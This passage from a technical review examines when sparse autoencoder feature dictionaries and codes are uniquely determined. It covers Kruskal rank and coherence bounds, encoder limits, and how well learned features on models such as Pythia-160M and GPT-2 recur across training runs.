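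In a simulation of gene activity, five regulatory proteins controlled 178 genes. The gene network came from published experiments on mice, but the measurements were simulated. The method recovered the concentrations of all five proteins with an average correlation close to 1, compared with 0.66 for the sparse method and 0.57 for the autoencoder.

### Assumptions and recovery

The table lists population results with the extra conditions discussed above. For comparison, the first two rows give the impossibility result and the theorem for matched post-nonlinear views.

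| Result | Views and mixing | Main assumptions | What the data determine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence alone | One view, any smooth invertible function | Independent factors | Infinitely many different sets of factors fit |
| Lyu and Fu | Two views, one distortion per channel | Exactly shared factors; private factors that vary freely | Shared factors up to an invertible linear map |
| Lyu and colleagues | Two views, any smooth invertible functions | Exactly shared factors; independent shared and private blocks | Shared block up to an invertible function; also the private block if it has one factor |
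| Han and colleagues | Two views, any invertible functions | Jointly Gaussian sources or certain other distributions; ρ_d > ρ₁²; whitening | Each view's source, including its noise, up to an affine map |
| Han and colleagues | Three or more views, any smooth invertible functions | Gaussian factors and noise; the same correlation condition for every pair if outputs are limited; whitening | Directions in each view that correlate with every other view, up to rotation |
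| Nguyen and Fu | One view, smooth invertible function | Sufficiently diverse gradients at every point; each weight depends only on its own factor | Each factor up to order and an invertible function of one variable |

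## When a sparse feature dictionary is unique

Photographs call for an unrestricted mixing function, but the model behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is linear:

h = Dz,

where the activation h has n entries, the feature dictionary D has m columns of length one, with m greater than n, and the code z has at most k nonzero entries. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with n = 768, m = 4,096 and k = 40 on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model.

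Since D has no inverse, only sparsity can single out one code. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of identifiability. The code is identifiable if an analyst who knows D can work out z from h. The dictionary is identifiable if the activations alone determine D, up to the order and scale of its columns. An analyst with the right dictionary can still read the wrong features from an activation.

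### When the code is unique

Each activation has at most one k-sparse code (a code with at most k nonzero entries) if and only if the Kruskal rank of the dictionary D, the largest r for which every r columns are linearly independent, is at least 2k. Suppose two k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every 2k columns are independent, z − z′ must be zero, so the codes are the same. Conversely, if some 2k columns are dependent, a weighted sum of them is zero, with weights not all zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side gives two different k-sparse codes for one activation. Many papers state this condition as "spark above 2k", where the spark is the smallest number of dependent columns.

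The smallest interesting failure has three directions in the plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2.

Suppose a dictionary has three features, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2. Any two are linearly independent but all three are not, so the Kruskal rank is 2 and only codes with one active feature are unique. If d₁ stands for "tree" and d₂ for "sidewalk", and both are active with strength 1, the activation is (1, 1), which is also √2 times d₃. The second description is sparser by either measure, since it has one active feature instead of two and a total strength of about 1.41 instead of 2. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) calls such a blend "sidewalktree".

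If the tree has strength 3 and the sidewalk strength 1, three codes with two active features fit: the correct code (3, 1, 0), as well as (2, 0, 1.41) and (0, −2, 4.24). Counting active features doesn't distinguish them. A penalty on the sum of absolute strengths selects (2, 0, 1.41), because its sum is 3.41, compared with 4 for the correct code and 6.24 for the third. The penalty therefore represents the scene as some tree and some sidewalktree.

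### A bound that analysts can compute

Nobody can check the Kruskal rank of a large dictionary directly. With 4,096 columns and k = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 columns to test. A cheap substitute is the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different columns. Every k-sparse code is unique if

(2k − 1)μ < 1.

To see why, suppose that 2k columns are dependent, so that Σ v_j d_j = 0, and let v_i be the weight with the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product with d_i gives v_i = −Σ v_j (d_i·d_j), where the sum runs over the other 2k − 1 columns. The right side is at most (2k − 1)μ|v_i| in absolute value, which is smaller than |v_i|. This is a contradiction, so the columns are independent.

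A coherence of 0.1 therefore guarantees uniqueness for up to five active features. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a looser inequality for m-sparse codes, (m − 1)μ < 1. This guarantees only that any m columns are independent, but comparing two codes can involve 2m columns. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) is the sum of the first two coordinate directions, and also the sum of (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½). These four directions have a coherence of 0.5, so they satisfy the looser inequality for two active features even though the code isn't unique.

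Five active features is far below the 40 in the SAEs of Nelson and colleagues, and no dictionary of that size could extend the guarantee to 40. The inner products of its 4,096 columns form a matrix of rank at most 768 with ones on the diagonal, so the squared entries must add up to at least 4,096²/768. The coherence is therefore at least 0.033, which limits the guarantee to at most 15 active features. A guarantee for 40 would need a coherence below 0.013.

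A dictionary that fails the bound may still have unique codes, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. A random dictionary of this size has a coherence of about 0.19, so the bound guarantees uniqueness only for codes with up to three active features. But any 768 of its columns are linearly independent with probability one, so codes with up to 384 active features are unique.

That figure is as misleadingly high as the other is low, because it ignores noise. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, uses a condition with a margin, much like the robust version of Kruskal rank. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property if, for some δ below 1,

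(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k nonzero entries. Random dictionaries very probably have this property if n is larger than a constant times k ln(m/k). In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovery set in when the constant was about 2. For m = 4,096 and k = 40, this would require about 370 dimensions, so 768 would be plenty. But a trained dictionary isn't random, and related features may have directions that lie close together.

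### Nonnegative codes

Most SAEs produce only nonnegative codes, which relaxes the requirement. The difference z − z′ then has at most k positive and at most k negative entries, so only dependences with that pattern can make two codes produce the same vector. For example, three directions in the plane at angles of 120 degrees have Kruskal rank 2, while signed codes with two active features would need 4. The only dependence is that the three directions sum to zero, which gives all three weights the same sign, so nonnegative codes with two active features are unique. Nonnegativity doesn't help in the tree and sidewalk example, because d₁ + d₂ = √2 d₃ has two terms on one side and one on the other.

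Requiring codes to be nonnegative also creates a problem. Nelson and colleagues point to earlier work that found trained dictionaries often contain a direction d and a near copy of −d. An exact pair of opposites has a coherence of 1 and reduces the dictionary's Kruskal rank to 1, so the general condition fails even for one active feature. Nonnegative codes with one active feature are still unique, but those with two are not. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two features with opposite directions have strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is the same as if the first had strength 0.2 and the second were absent, so no method can recover the original strengths. Nelson and colleagues avoid the need for such pairs by letting the codes be negative.

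### When the activations determine the dictionary

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that the same Kruskal-rank condition also makes an unknown dictionary D unique if the data are varied enough. Suppose D has Kruskal rank at least 2k and the activations come from k + 1 random codes for every combination of k active features. Then, with probability one, any dictionary with m columns that reproduces all the activations exactly from k-sparse codes is the same as D, apart from the order and scale of its columns. The other dictionary doesn't have to satisfy any further condition, so a learning algorithm that achieves a perfect sparse fit has found the true dictionary.

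The proof is short for k = 1. Each activation is a multiple of one column of D, and any other dictionary that fits the activations must also reproduce each one with a single column. Each column of D is therefore a multiple of a column in the other dictionary. Two columns of D can't be multiples of the same column, since they would then be multiples of each other and D would have Kruskal rank 1. Both dictionaries have m columns, so their columns match one to one.

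For k = 2, the activations with features 1 and 2 active spread over one plane, and those with features 1 and 3 active spread over another. With enough samples in each plane, some pair of columns in the competing dictionary must span that plane. The two planes meet only in the line through d₁. Every pair of columns in one dictionary can match a pair in the other only if the competing dictionary's columns lie along lines through single features like this one. For larger k, Hillar and Sommer repeat the step, reducing groups of k features to groups of k − 1, and so on down to single features.

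Varied combinations are essential to this argument. If trees and sidewalks always appear together, with varying strengths, the activations fill the plane of d₁ and d₂, and nothing marks out these two directions within it. Any other pair of directions in the plane fits as well, just as any invertible matrix Q could be inserted into an ordinary linear mixture. (Nonnegative codes would exclude some of these pairs but not all.)

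The number of possible combinations of active features is a serious obstacle. Ten features of which two are active give 45 pairs, so 135 activations, three per pair, are enough. With 4,096 features of which 40 are active, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ combinations, but Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million activations. Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning succeeds in computer experiments with less data than their theorem requires, and leave open how far this requirement can be reduced. The theorem also assumes an exact fit and doesn't establish whether training will find one.

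Hillar and Sommer compare only dictionaries of the same size. Peng and colleagues address the practical case, where the analyst chooses the size without knowing the true one. They assume that codes are nonnegative, that both dictionaries satisfy a margin condition like the lower half of the restricted isometry property, and that activations richly cover every combination of k features. Under these assumptions, no dictionary of any size can reproduce every activation with fewer than k active features. A dictionary with fewer than m directions can reproduce every activation only if it needs at least 2k active features for some of them.

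A smaller vocabulary can make descriptions longer. Someone with the word "sidewalktree" but no word for "tree" can describe a lone tree only by adding a second word that means "no sidewalk". The blended word saves a word when a sidewalk and a tree appear together, but requires an extra one when the tree appears alone. Having a separate word for "tree" therefore shortens descriptions only if the data include lone trees and the fit must be exact for them too.

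### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

Nelson and colleagues ask whether two SAEs trained separately on the same distribution must agree. They first prove that agreement on the dictionary is not enough. Their construction puts four directions in one plane, for example

(1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5.

The activation (3, 3) equals both 3 times the sum of the first pair and √5 times the sum of the second pair. Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore each reconstruct the activation perfectly using two active features, yet have no active feature in common. The dictionary violates the 2k condition because its Kruskal rank is 2, and two active features require a rank of at least 4.

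Their positive theorem needs far fewer combinations than Hillar and Sommer's. It requires that both SAEs satisfy these conditions, among others:

- For any two activations in the data, the columns active in either one together satisfy the restricted isometry property. Combinations that never occur don't matter.
- For every feature, the data contain two combinations that have only this feature in common. Any two features also occur in a pair of combinations that don't overlap.
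- Whenever a combination occurs, the strengths of its k features fill some region of k-dimensional space.
- The reconstruction error is below a certain bound for every activation.

The two dictionaries and their codes then agree up to order and sign, with a discrepancy that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The argument is symmetric in the two dictionaries, so it would also apply to a trained SAE and the true dictionary if the true dictionary and its codes met the same conditions.

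The condition on strengths corrects the original version, which required only one batch of k sufficiently different codes for each combination. While translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, Nelson and colleagues noticed that the other SAE might assign the corresponding k activations to different combinations. The proof needs a batch that each SAE assigns to a single combination, and a whole region of strengths always contains one.

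The theorem permits only a tiny reconstruction error because its proof divides the region among all the combinations the other SAE might use, then raises a resulting length to the power k. For 4,096 directions and k = 40, the formula allows an error of less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ times the length of the largest activation. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, which keeps the k largest entries of each code, had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length one. The theorem therefore shows which properties favour agreement but gives no guarantee for a real SAE, so agreement between separate runs has to be measured.

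None of these theorems concerns the training process. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a particular training algorithm, which adapts the SAE's biases, recovers all the features when the data follow the paper's statistical model.

### Why a one-layer encoder can miss the code

Even with the right dictionary and a unique sparsest code, an SAE may output a different code. Sparse coding finds the sparsest code by solving an optimisation problem for each activation. An SAE instead uses a fixed encoder that multiplies h by a matrix W, adds a bias, and sets the negative entries or all but the k largest to zero. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that this gap vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

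O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that such an encoder cannot recover every code when k is at least 2 and m exceeds n. In short, they argue that if features i and j are both active, output i must equal z_i whatever the value of z_j. Row i of W must therefore be perpendicular to d_j and have an inner product of 1 with d_i. If any two features can be active together, WD must be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But W has only n columns, so WD has rank at most n, which is less than m.

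Suppose the encoder for the three directions at 120 degrees uses those directions as the rows of W, with no bias. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 0.7, the encoder computes 0.7, −0.35 and −0.35, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct code. If the true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0), the output is (0.45, 0.15, 0), which has the right features but the wrong strengths. If the true code is (0.4, 0.2, 0), the output is (0.3, 0, 0), which misses the second feature.

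Cui and colleagues reach the same output from the strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and attribute the loss to the SAE, but the encoder causes only part of it. Since the three directions sum to zero, subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged, so even a perfect method would return (0.4, 0.2, 0). They also prove that this type of encoder recovers the features when they are so rare that two are almost never active at once. In that limit, the true features are the unique optimum, provided that no two feature directions have a positive inner product and the SAE has as many directions as there are features.

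The rank argument casts doubt on a 2025 result reported in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*. According to that result, a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error satisfies a round-trip condition, which implies a spark above 2k and hence unique features. If the condition is that encoding Dz returns z for every k-sparse z, a one-layer encoder with more directions than dimensions can't satisfy it when k is 2 or more. Zero error on the training data would not be enough to establish the condition.

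O'Neill and colleagues limit their claim to exact recovery of every possible code. A one-layer encoder may still do well on typical codes, and the argument doesn't apply to an encoder with several layers. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) work out how many dimensions a linear readout needs when small errors are acceptable. A linear readout of feature i also picks up a little of every other active feature, in proportion to the inner product of its readout vector with that feature's direction. To keep the total error below ε with k active features, each contribution has to be around ε/k. Inner products between random directions shrink only as 1/√n, so the dimension n has to grow roughly as k². Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions does much better, and that adding a bias and an activation function doesn't help much. A nonlinear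 method needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

For a million features with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. Both figures come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to one, so they are only rough. A typical language model has about 4,096 dimensions per layer, which by these estimates is enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one.

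Better encoders help when the data come from a sparse dictionary. In tests by O'Neill and colleagues with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features, networks with a hidden layer predicted the true codes better than a one-layer encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. Nelson and colleagues replaced the one-layer encoder with one that refines its estimate in five steps. The reconstruction error fell from 0.318 to 0.001 on activations generated from a random dictionary, but only from 0.179 to 0.148 on activations from Pythia-160M.

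Replacing the encoder can't repair a wrong dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations from a known dictionary and solved for each code separately. This recovered the factors almost perfectly when they used the true dictionary, even with 10,000 factors. With an SAE's learned dictionary, it did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder, because many learned directions were far from the true ones.

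## Do learned features recur across training runs and match known factors?

Learned features can differ between training runs for two reasons. A retrained network may represent its inputs differently, and a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same network's activations may learn a different dictionary. The theory of unique dictionaries assumes fixed activations, so it applies only to the second case.

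Whether learned features recur across training runs is a separate question from whether they match the factors that generated the data. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call a representation statistically identifiable if every training run produces it, up to a stated ambiguity, and structurally identifiable if it also matches those hidden factors. Statistical identifiability can be tested by training again, but testing structural identifiability requires knowing the factors.

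### Does a retrained network have the same representation?

A 2021 theorem by Roeder and colleagues covers the last layer of classifiers and next-token predictors. Such a network turns an input x into a vector η(x), stores a vector t(y) for each possible answer y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(η(x)·t(y)). The log of the probability ratio between y and a reference answer y₀ is therefore η(x)·(t(y) − t(y₀)). If two trained networks give the same probabilities for every input, these inner products are also the same in both.

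If η(x) has n entries, choose n answers whose differences t(y) − t(y₀) are linearly independent, and make them the rows of a matrix T. The second network has a corresponding matrix T′. Then Tη(x) = T′η′(x), and if T′ is invertible too,

η′(x) = T′⁻¹T η(x) for every x.

The two representations therefore differ only by an invertible linear map.

This ambiguity matters little for sparse features. If h = Dz in one network and h′ = Mh in the other, then h′ = (MD)z, so the same codes z describe both. D and MD also have the same Kruskal rank, because an invertible M keeps linearly independent columns independent. But M changes lengths and angles, so an SAE that minimises squared error may learn different features in the two networks.

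Identical predictions are a strong assumption. According to Nelson and colleagues, Nielsen and colleagues later showed that two language models' predictions can be close by the usual measure of distance even when their representations are not similar.

For intermediate layers, Nelson and colleagues split the network into f, which computes the chosen layer, and g, which computes the output from it. They assume that every run learns the same overall function. If g preserved all small distances, the map from one run's layer to another's would preserve them too, and such a map can only rotate, reflect and shift. Real networks stretch distances. If g changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction, the two representations agree after a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

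c√(2L + L²),

where c doesn't depend on L. The square root is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so even slight stretching weakens the guarantee considerably. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that L is hard to measure. No finite L exists if the later layers ignore some direction of the activations.

Independent component analysis (ICA) can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Whitening reduces an unknown linear map to a rotation, and ICA then picks the rotation that maximizes a measure such as non-Gaussianity. Only the order and signs of the coordinates remain unknown. If the representations agreed to within ε before ICA, the error after ICA is at most Kε + K′ε² for some constants K and K′.

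Two runs can agree on coordinates that don't come from independent factors, as long as one rotation scores clearly better than the others. The coordinates they agree on may therefore match nothing in the world. To recover the true factors, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the process generating the data nearly preserves distances and that the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. In their experiments, ICA applied to an ordinary autoencoder was competitive with the best methods at separating planted factors. When applied to a large model of microscope images, ICA separated biological differences between cells from differences between laboratory batches.

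ICA can't replace a feature dictionary, however, because it returns at most as many coordinates as the layer has dimensions.

### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

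Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Even by this lenient standard, which allows angles of up to 46 degrees, the SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

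Training seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M produced matches for only a few more features. On average, about 35% of a run's features still appeared in none of the other eight runs. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the closest feature in another run responded to single characters inside longer words.

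These results contradicted earlier reports, such as *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which found its training runs robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the earlier SAEs being smaller and using a penalty on total strength instead of TopK. In their own tests, SAEs with that penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, and agreement fell with more features or a higher k.

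Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often features recur across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average feature recurred in about 75% of runs. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

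Some features may fail to recur across training runs because they lie in a shared subspace. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in a single plane, and activated eight at a time. The SAEs found the other 80 features in nearly every run, but each feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The theory of unique codes predicts difficulty with such features, since three directions in one plane limit the dictionary's Kruskal rank to 2.

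GPT-2's unstable features are much less confined, with an effective dimension 59–65% of the layer's, compared with 80–81% for stable features. The main directions of the unstable group recurred across runs, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable feature.

### Attempts to make the runs agree

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if separate runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. To bring a TopK SAE closer to this standard, Nelson and colleagues allowed negative codes, used the five-step encoder, and penalised pairs of directions that are far from perpendicular and likely to be active together.

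The table shows how well pairs of runs agreed after each change. "Directions" is the average cosine similarity of matched features. "Active" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Planted data: directions | Planted data: active | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
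| With negative codes | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty too | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder too | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

For Pythia, negative codes raised the overlap from about 23 to about 31 of the 40 active features. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the worst agreement, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to optimisation. On a vision model, the version with the penalty had the highest overlap, at 0.59 compared with 0.52 for TopK.

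Part of the improvement on planted data came from the design of the test. The planted codes could be positive or negative, so a TopK SAE with nonnegative codes would have needed 8,192 directions to represent 4,096 features and their opposites, but it had only 4,096.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) drop the encoder and solve for each activation's code separately throughout training. They then re-estimate feature strengths without the sparsity penalty and discourage similar directions from being active together. Across four vision and language settings, agreement between runs was 17.6% higher for dictionaries and 35.9% higher for codes than the average of six SAE variants. The method also recovered planted dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 features almost perfectly. With 12,288 equally frequent features, a TopK SAE's directions had an average similarity of 0.18 to the true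 ones.

More data can help too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that as the amount of data grows, the features of an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it converge to those of an SAE trained on all of it. They assume that training finds the optimum and that all optima share one set of features.

### Splitting and absorption

Learned dictionaries can have unstable features, and they can also divide concepts in the wrong places. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces a smaller SAE's broad feature with several narrow ones. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but doesn't respond to some of the cases it should cover, because a narrower feature responds to them instead.

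Suppose a network represents "animal" by the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the animal is a dog. A cat gives the activation (1, 0) and a dog gives (1, 1). With the true dictionary, representing a dog takes two active features with a total strength of 2. An SAE can instead learn (1, 0) and the blend (1, 1)/√2, which reproduces a dog exactly with one active feature of strength 1.41. The SAE's first feature then looks like "animal" but responds to every animal except dogs.

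Blending the dog and animal features doesn't make the data harder to describe, because every dog is an animal. A feature that blends trees and sidewalks, however, makes it harder to describe one without the other. The dog and animal data never contain the direction (0, 1) alone, so they lack the varied combinations that make a dictionary unique.

Peng and colleagues found that SAEs of different sizes can learn different features from text embeddings. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature responded to the initial letter "a" and detected 96% of the cases starting with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 features, the corresponding feature detected only 24% of them, and a separate "ab" feature detected 87%.

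Their theory assumes that true, or "atomic", features exist, and implies that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most frequent. It therefore predicts that lost broad features should return in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. Recovery of the "a" feature fell, then rose again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest ones, which suggests that overly strict sparsity caused the splitting.

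Two other predictions concern stability. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. The 70% figure is compatible with the low agreement Paulo and Belrose found, because small SAEs contain mainly frequent features, and both studies found that frequent features were the most likely to recur.

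### Tests with planted features

In planted tests, researchers build activations from a known dictionary and check whether an SAE recovers it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all features were equally frequent, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found three). The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

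In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and made some of them active only when a "parent" feature was active. None of 200 runs recovered the dictionary, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. A typical planted feature had a similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 to its closest learned direction. Doubling the training time, tested in only one setting, changed almost nothing.

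These SAEs failed even with no parent features, so nesting wasn't the cause. Their codes had about 75 to 123 active features on average, while the true codes had eight or fewer. With more active features than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly without finding the right directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that the wrong dictionary can reconstruct better than the right one. They generated data from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only five at a time. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions and the same limit.

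A small example shows why. Suppose two perpendicular features have strength 1 when active, and that feature 2 is active in 60% of the cases where feature 1 is. The SAE may use only one direction in these cases, and it rebuilds each of them as the same vector (1, a). The average squared error is

0.6(1 − a)² + 0.4a².

The true direction has a = 0 and an error of 0.6. The error is lowest at a = 0.6, where it is 0.24. If the SAE can also vary the strength of its code, the best a is 0.72. The learned direction therefore contains a large part of a different feature that tends to occur with the true one. Features that rarely occur together are mixed with a negative sign, so a feature for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

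Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if an SAE's limit on active features is below the true number, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error. They also started an SAE at the true dictionary with a limit of 1.8 active features instead of the correct 2, and training moved the SAE away from that dictionary. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active features.

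Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), is more realistic. They planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and a hierarchy, but gave the SAEs only 4,096 features because they expect real language models to contain more features than any SAE. The best SAE type detected its matched features with an average F1 score of 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Logistic regression trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.97. The SAE type that reconstructed its inputs best did poorly at finding the true features. Real networks may be harder still, since the benchmark assumes that every feature is a single direction.

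### What agreement and disagreement between runs show

If two runs give different dictionaries, the method doesn't recover a unique one. The overlap between runs also gives a rough upper limit on how many true features each run recovers. Suppose there are exactly as many true features as the SAE has, and each run recovers a fraction r of them. Then at least a fraction 2r − 1 of the true features must appear in both runs. The runs on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, so r could be at most 65%. Here a feature counts as recovered only if its encoder and decoder vectors are both within about 23 degrees of the correct ones, because two less accurate estimates of the same feature might not match each other.

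Training runs can disagree even when a true dictionary exists. In the planted tests one always existed, and many SAEs still failed to find it. A feature found in only one run may also be real. If a network has a million features and an SAE has room for 131,000, two runs may find different subsets of them.

Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, because every run has the same objective and can make the same mistake. In the example with two correlated features, every run that minimises the error learns a = 0.6, so the runs agree perfectly, but the direction they learn is 31 degrees from the true one. Similarly, diagnostic tests that measure the same biomarker agree even when the biomarker is misleading.

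Higher agreement between runs may also come with more absorption. Paulo and Belrose note that absorption becomes more common with fewer active features and longer training, and both changes made their runs agree more. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, though the available measure may not suit the layer they studied.

Choi and colleagues provide the best evidence that runs agree more when they recover the true features. Across their tests with planted features, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary and at 0.99 with recovery of the true codes. Methods that failed mostly failed differently on each run. But the planted features were active independently of one another, so the tests left out the correlations that push every run towards the same mixture.

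As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the large group of stable features nearly vanished. Stable features therefore depend on something the network learned, not just on how SAEs work. But a stable feature could still be a blend of two features that often occur together, because such a blend also depends on what the network learned.

Changing more than the seed is a stronger test. If "animal except dogs" results from strict sparsity, it may disappear when the analyst allows more active features, as the gap in the "a" feature did. This is why the comparisons by Peng and colleagues across dictionary sizes and collections of text are more informative than reruns. But all their SAEs used the same kind of objective, so a bias in that objective could go undetected in every comparison.

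### Features that are useful without being unique

One reply is that features don't have to be unique to be useful. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. This is reasonable for prediction, since a linear readout can work equally well from many different sets of coordinates.

The experiments partly support this. In one set of SAEs trained by Ghosh and colleagues, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed its inputs nearly as well as one trained on 500 million. But only 2% of its features closely matched those of the larger run, and with 50 million tokens only 29% did. On tests of how well features isolate or change a chosen concept, the SAEs trained on less data sometimes did better.

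Unstable features also contribute little to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and removing the unstable ones still did much less damage. Someone who needs only good reconstruction can therefore often ignore the disagreement between runs.

An SAE's usefulness is weak evidence that it has found the network's own features, because partly random SAEs can score about as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs while holding some components at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability (compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs), 0.69 on detecting concepts (compared with 0.72), and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour (compared with 0.72).

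The reply also doesn't cover more ambitious uses of SAEs. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and check, for example, that it will never lie. A missing feature matters as much as a wrong one for that purpose, and a single run misses many interpretable features that other runs find. Even a narrow use can go wrong if the analyst trusts a feature's label. A monitor built on the "a" feature of the 2,048-feature SAE would miss about three-quarters of the cases starting with "ab", and the analyst would discover this only by testing the monitor on such cases.

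## Simplex constraints and multiple views applied to network features

Retraining an SAE can reveal unstable features but can't stabilize them. To make features stable, some researchers build the dictionary from weighted averages of the data, which adds simplex structure. Others use multiple views by fitting one dictionary to several layers or models at once.

### Dictionaries built from averages of the data

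Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, keep every dictionary direction close to the data. They first summarise the activations by 32,000 cluster centres c₁, c₂ and so on, each the average of a group of similar activations. Direction j must then have the form

d_j = w_1j c₁ + w_2j c₂ + … + λ_j,

where the weights w_ij are nonnegative and sum to one. Without the correction λ_j, every direction lies in the convex hull of the data. The relaxed version allows a correction of limited length.

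Volume minimisation treats each sample as a weighted average of the factors' patterns. An archetypal SAE instead makes each pattern a weighted average of samples. Its codes are still sparse and have no fixed sum, so the uniqueness theorem for simplices doesn't cover it.

The constraint can exclude a correct direction. Suppose again that a cat gives the activation (1, 0) and a dog gives (1, 1). No average of these points lies along (0, 1), the direction for "dog", so an unrelaxed dictionary can't contain it. In general, if features can't cancel one another and d_j isn't a positive combination of other directions, the hull reaches d_j only when some activation contains feature j alone. This is the pure-sample condition, and an activation with 40 active features is far from meeting it.

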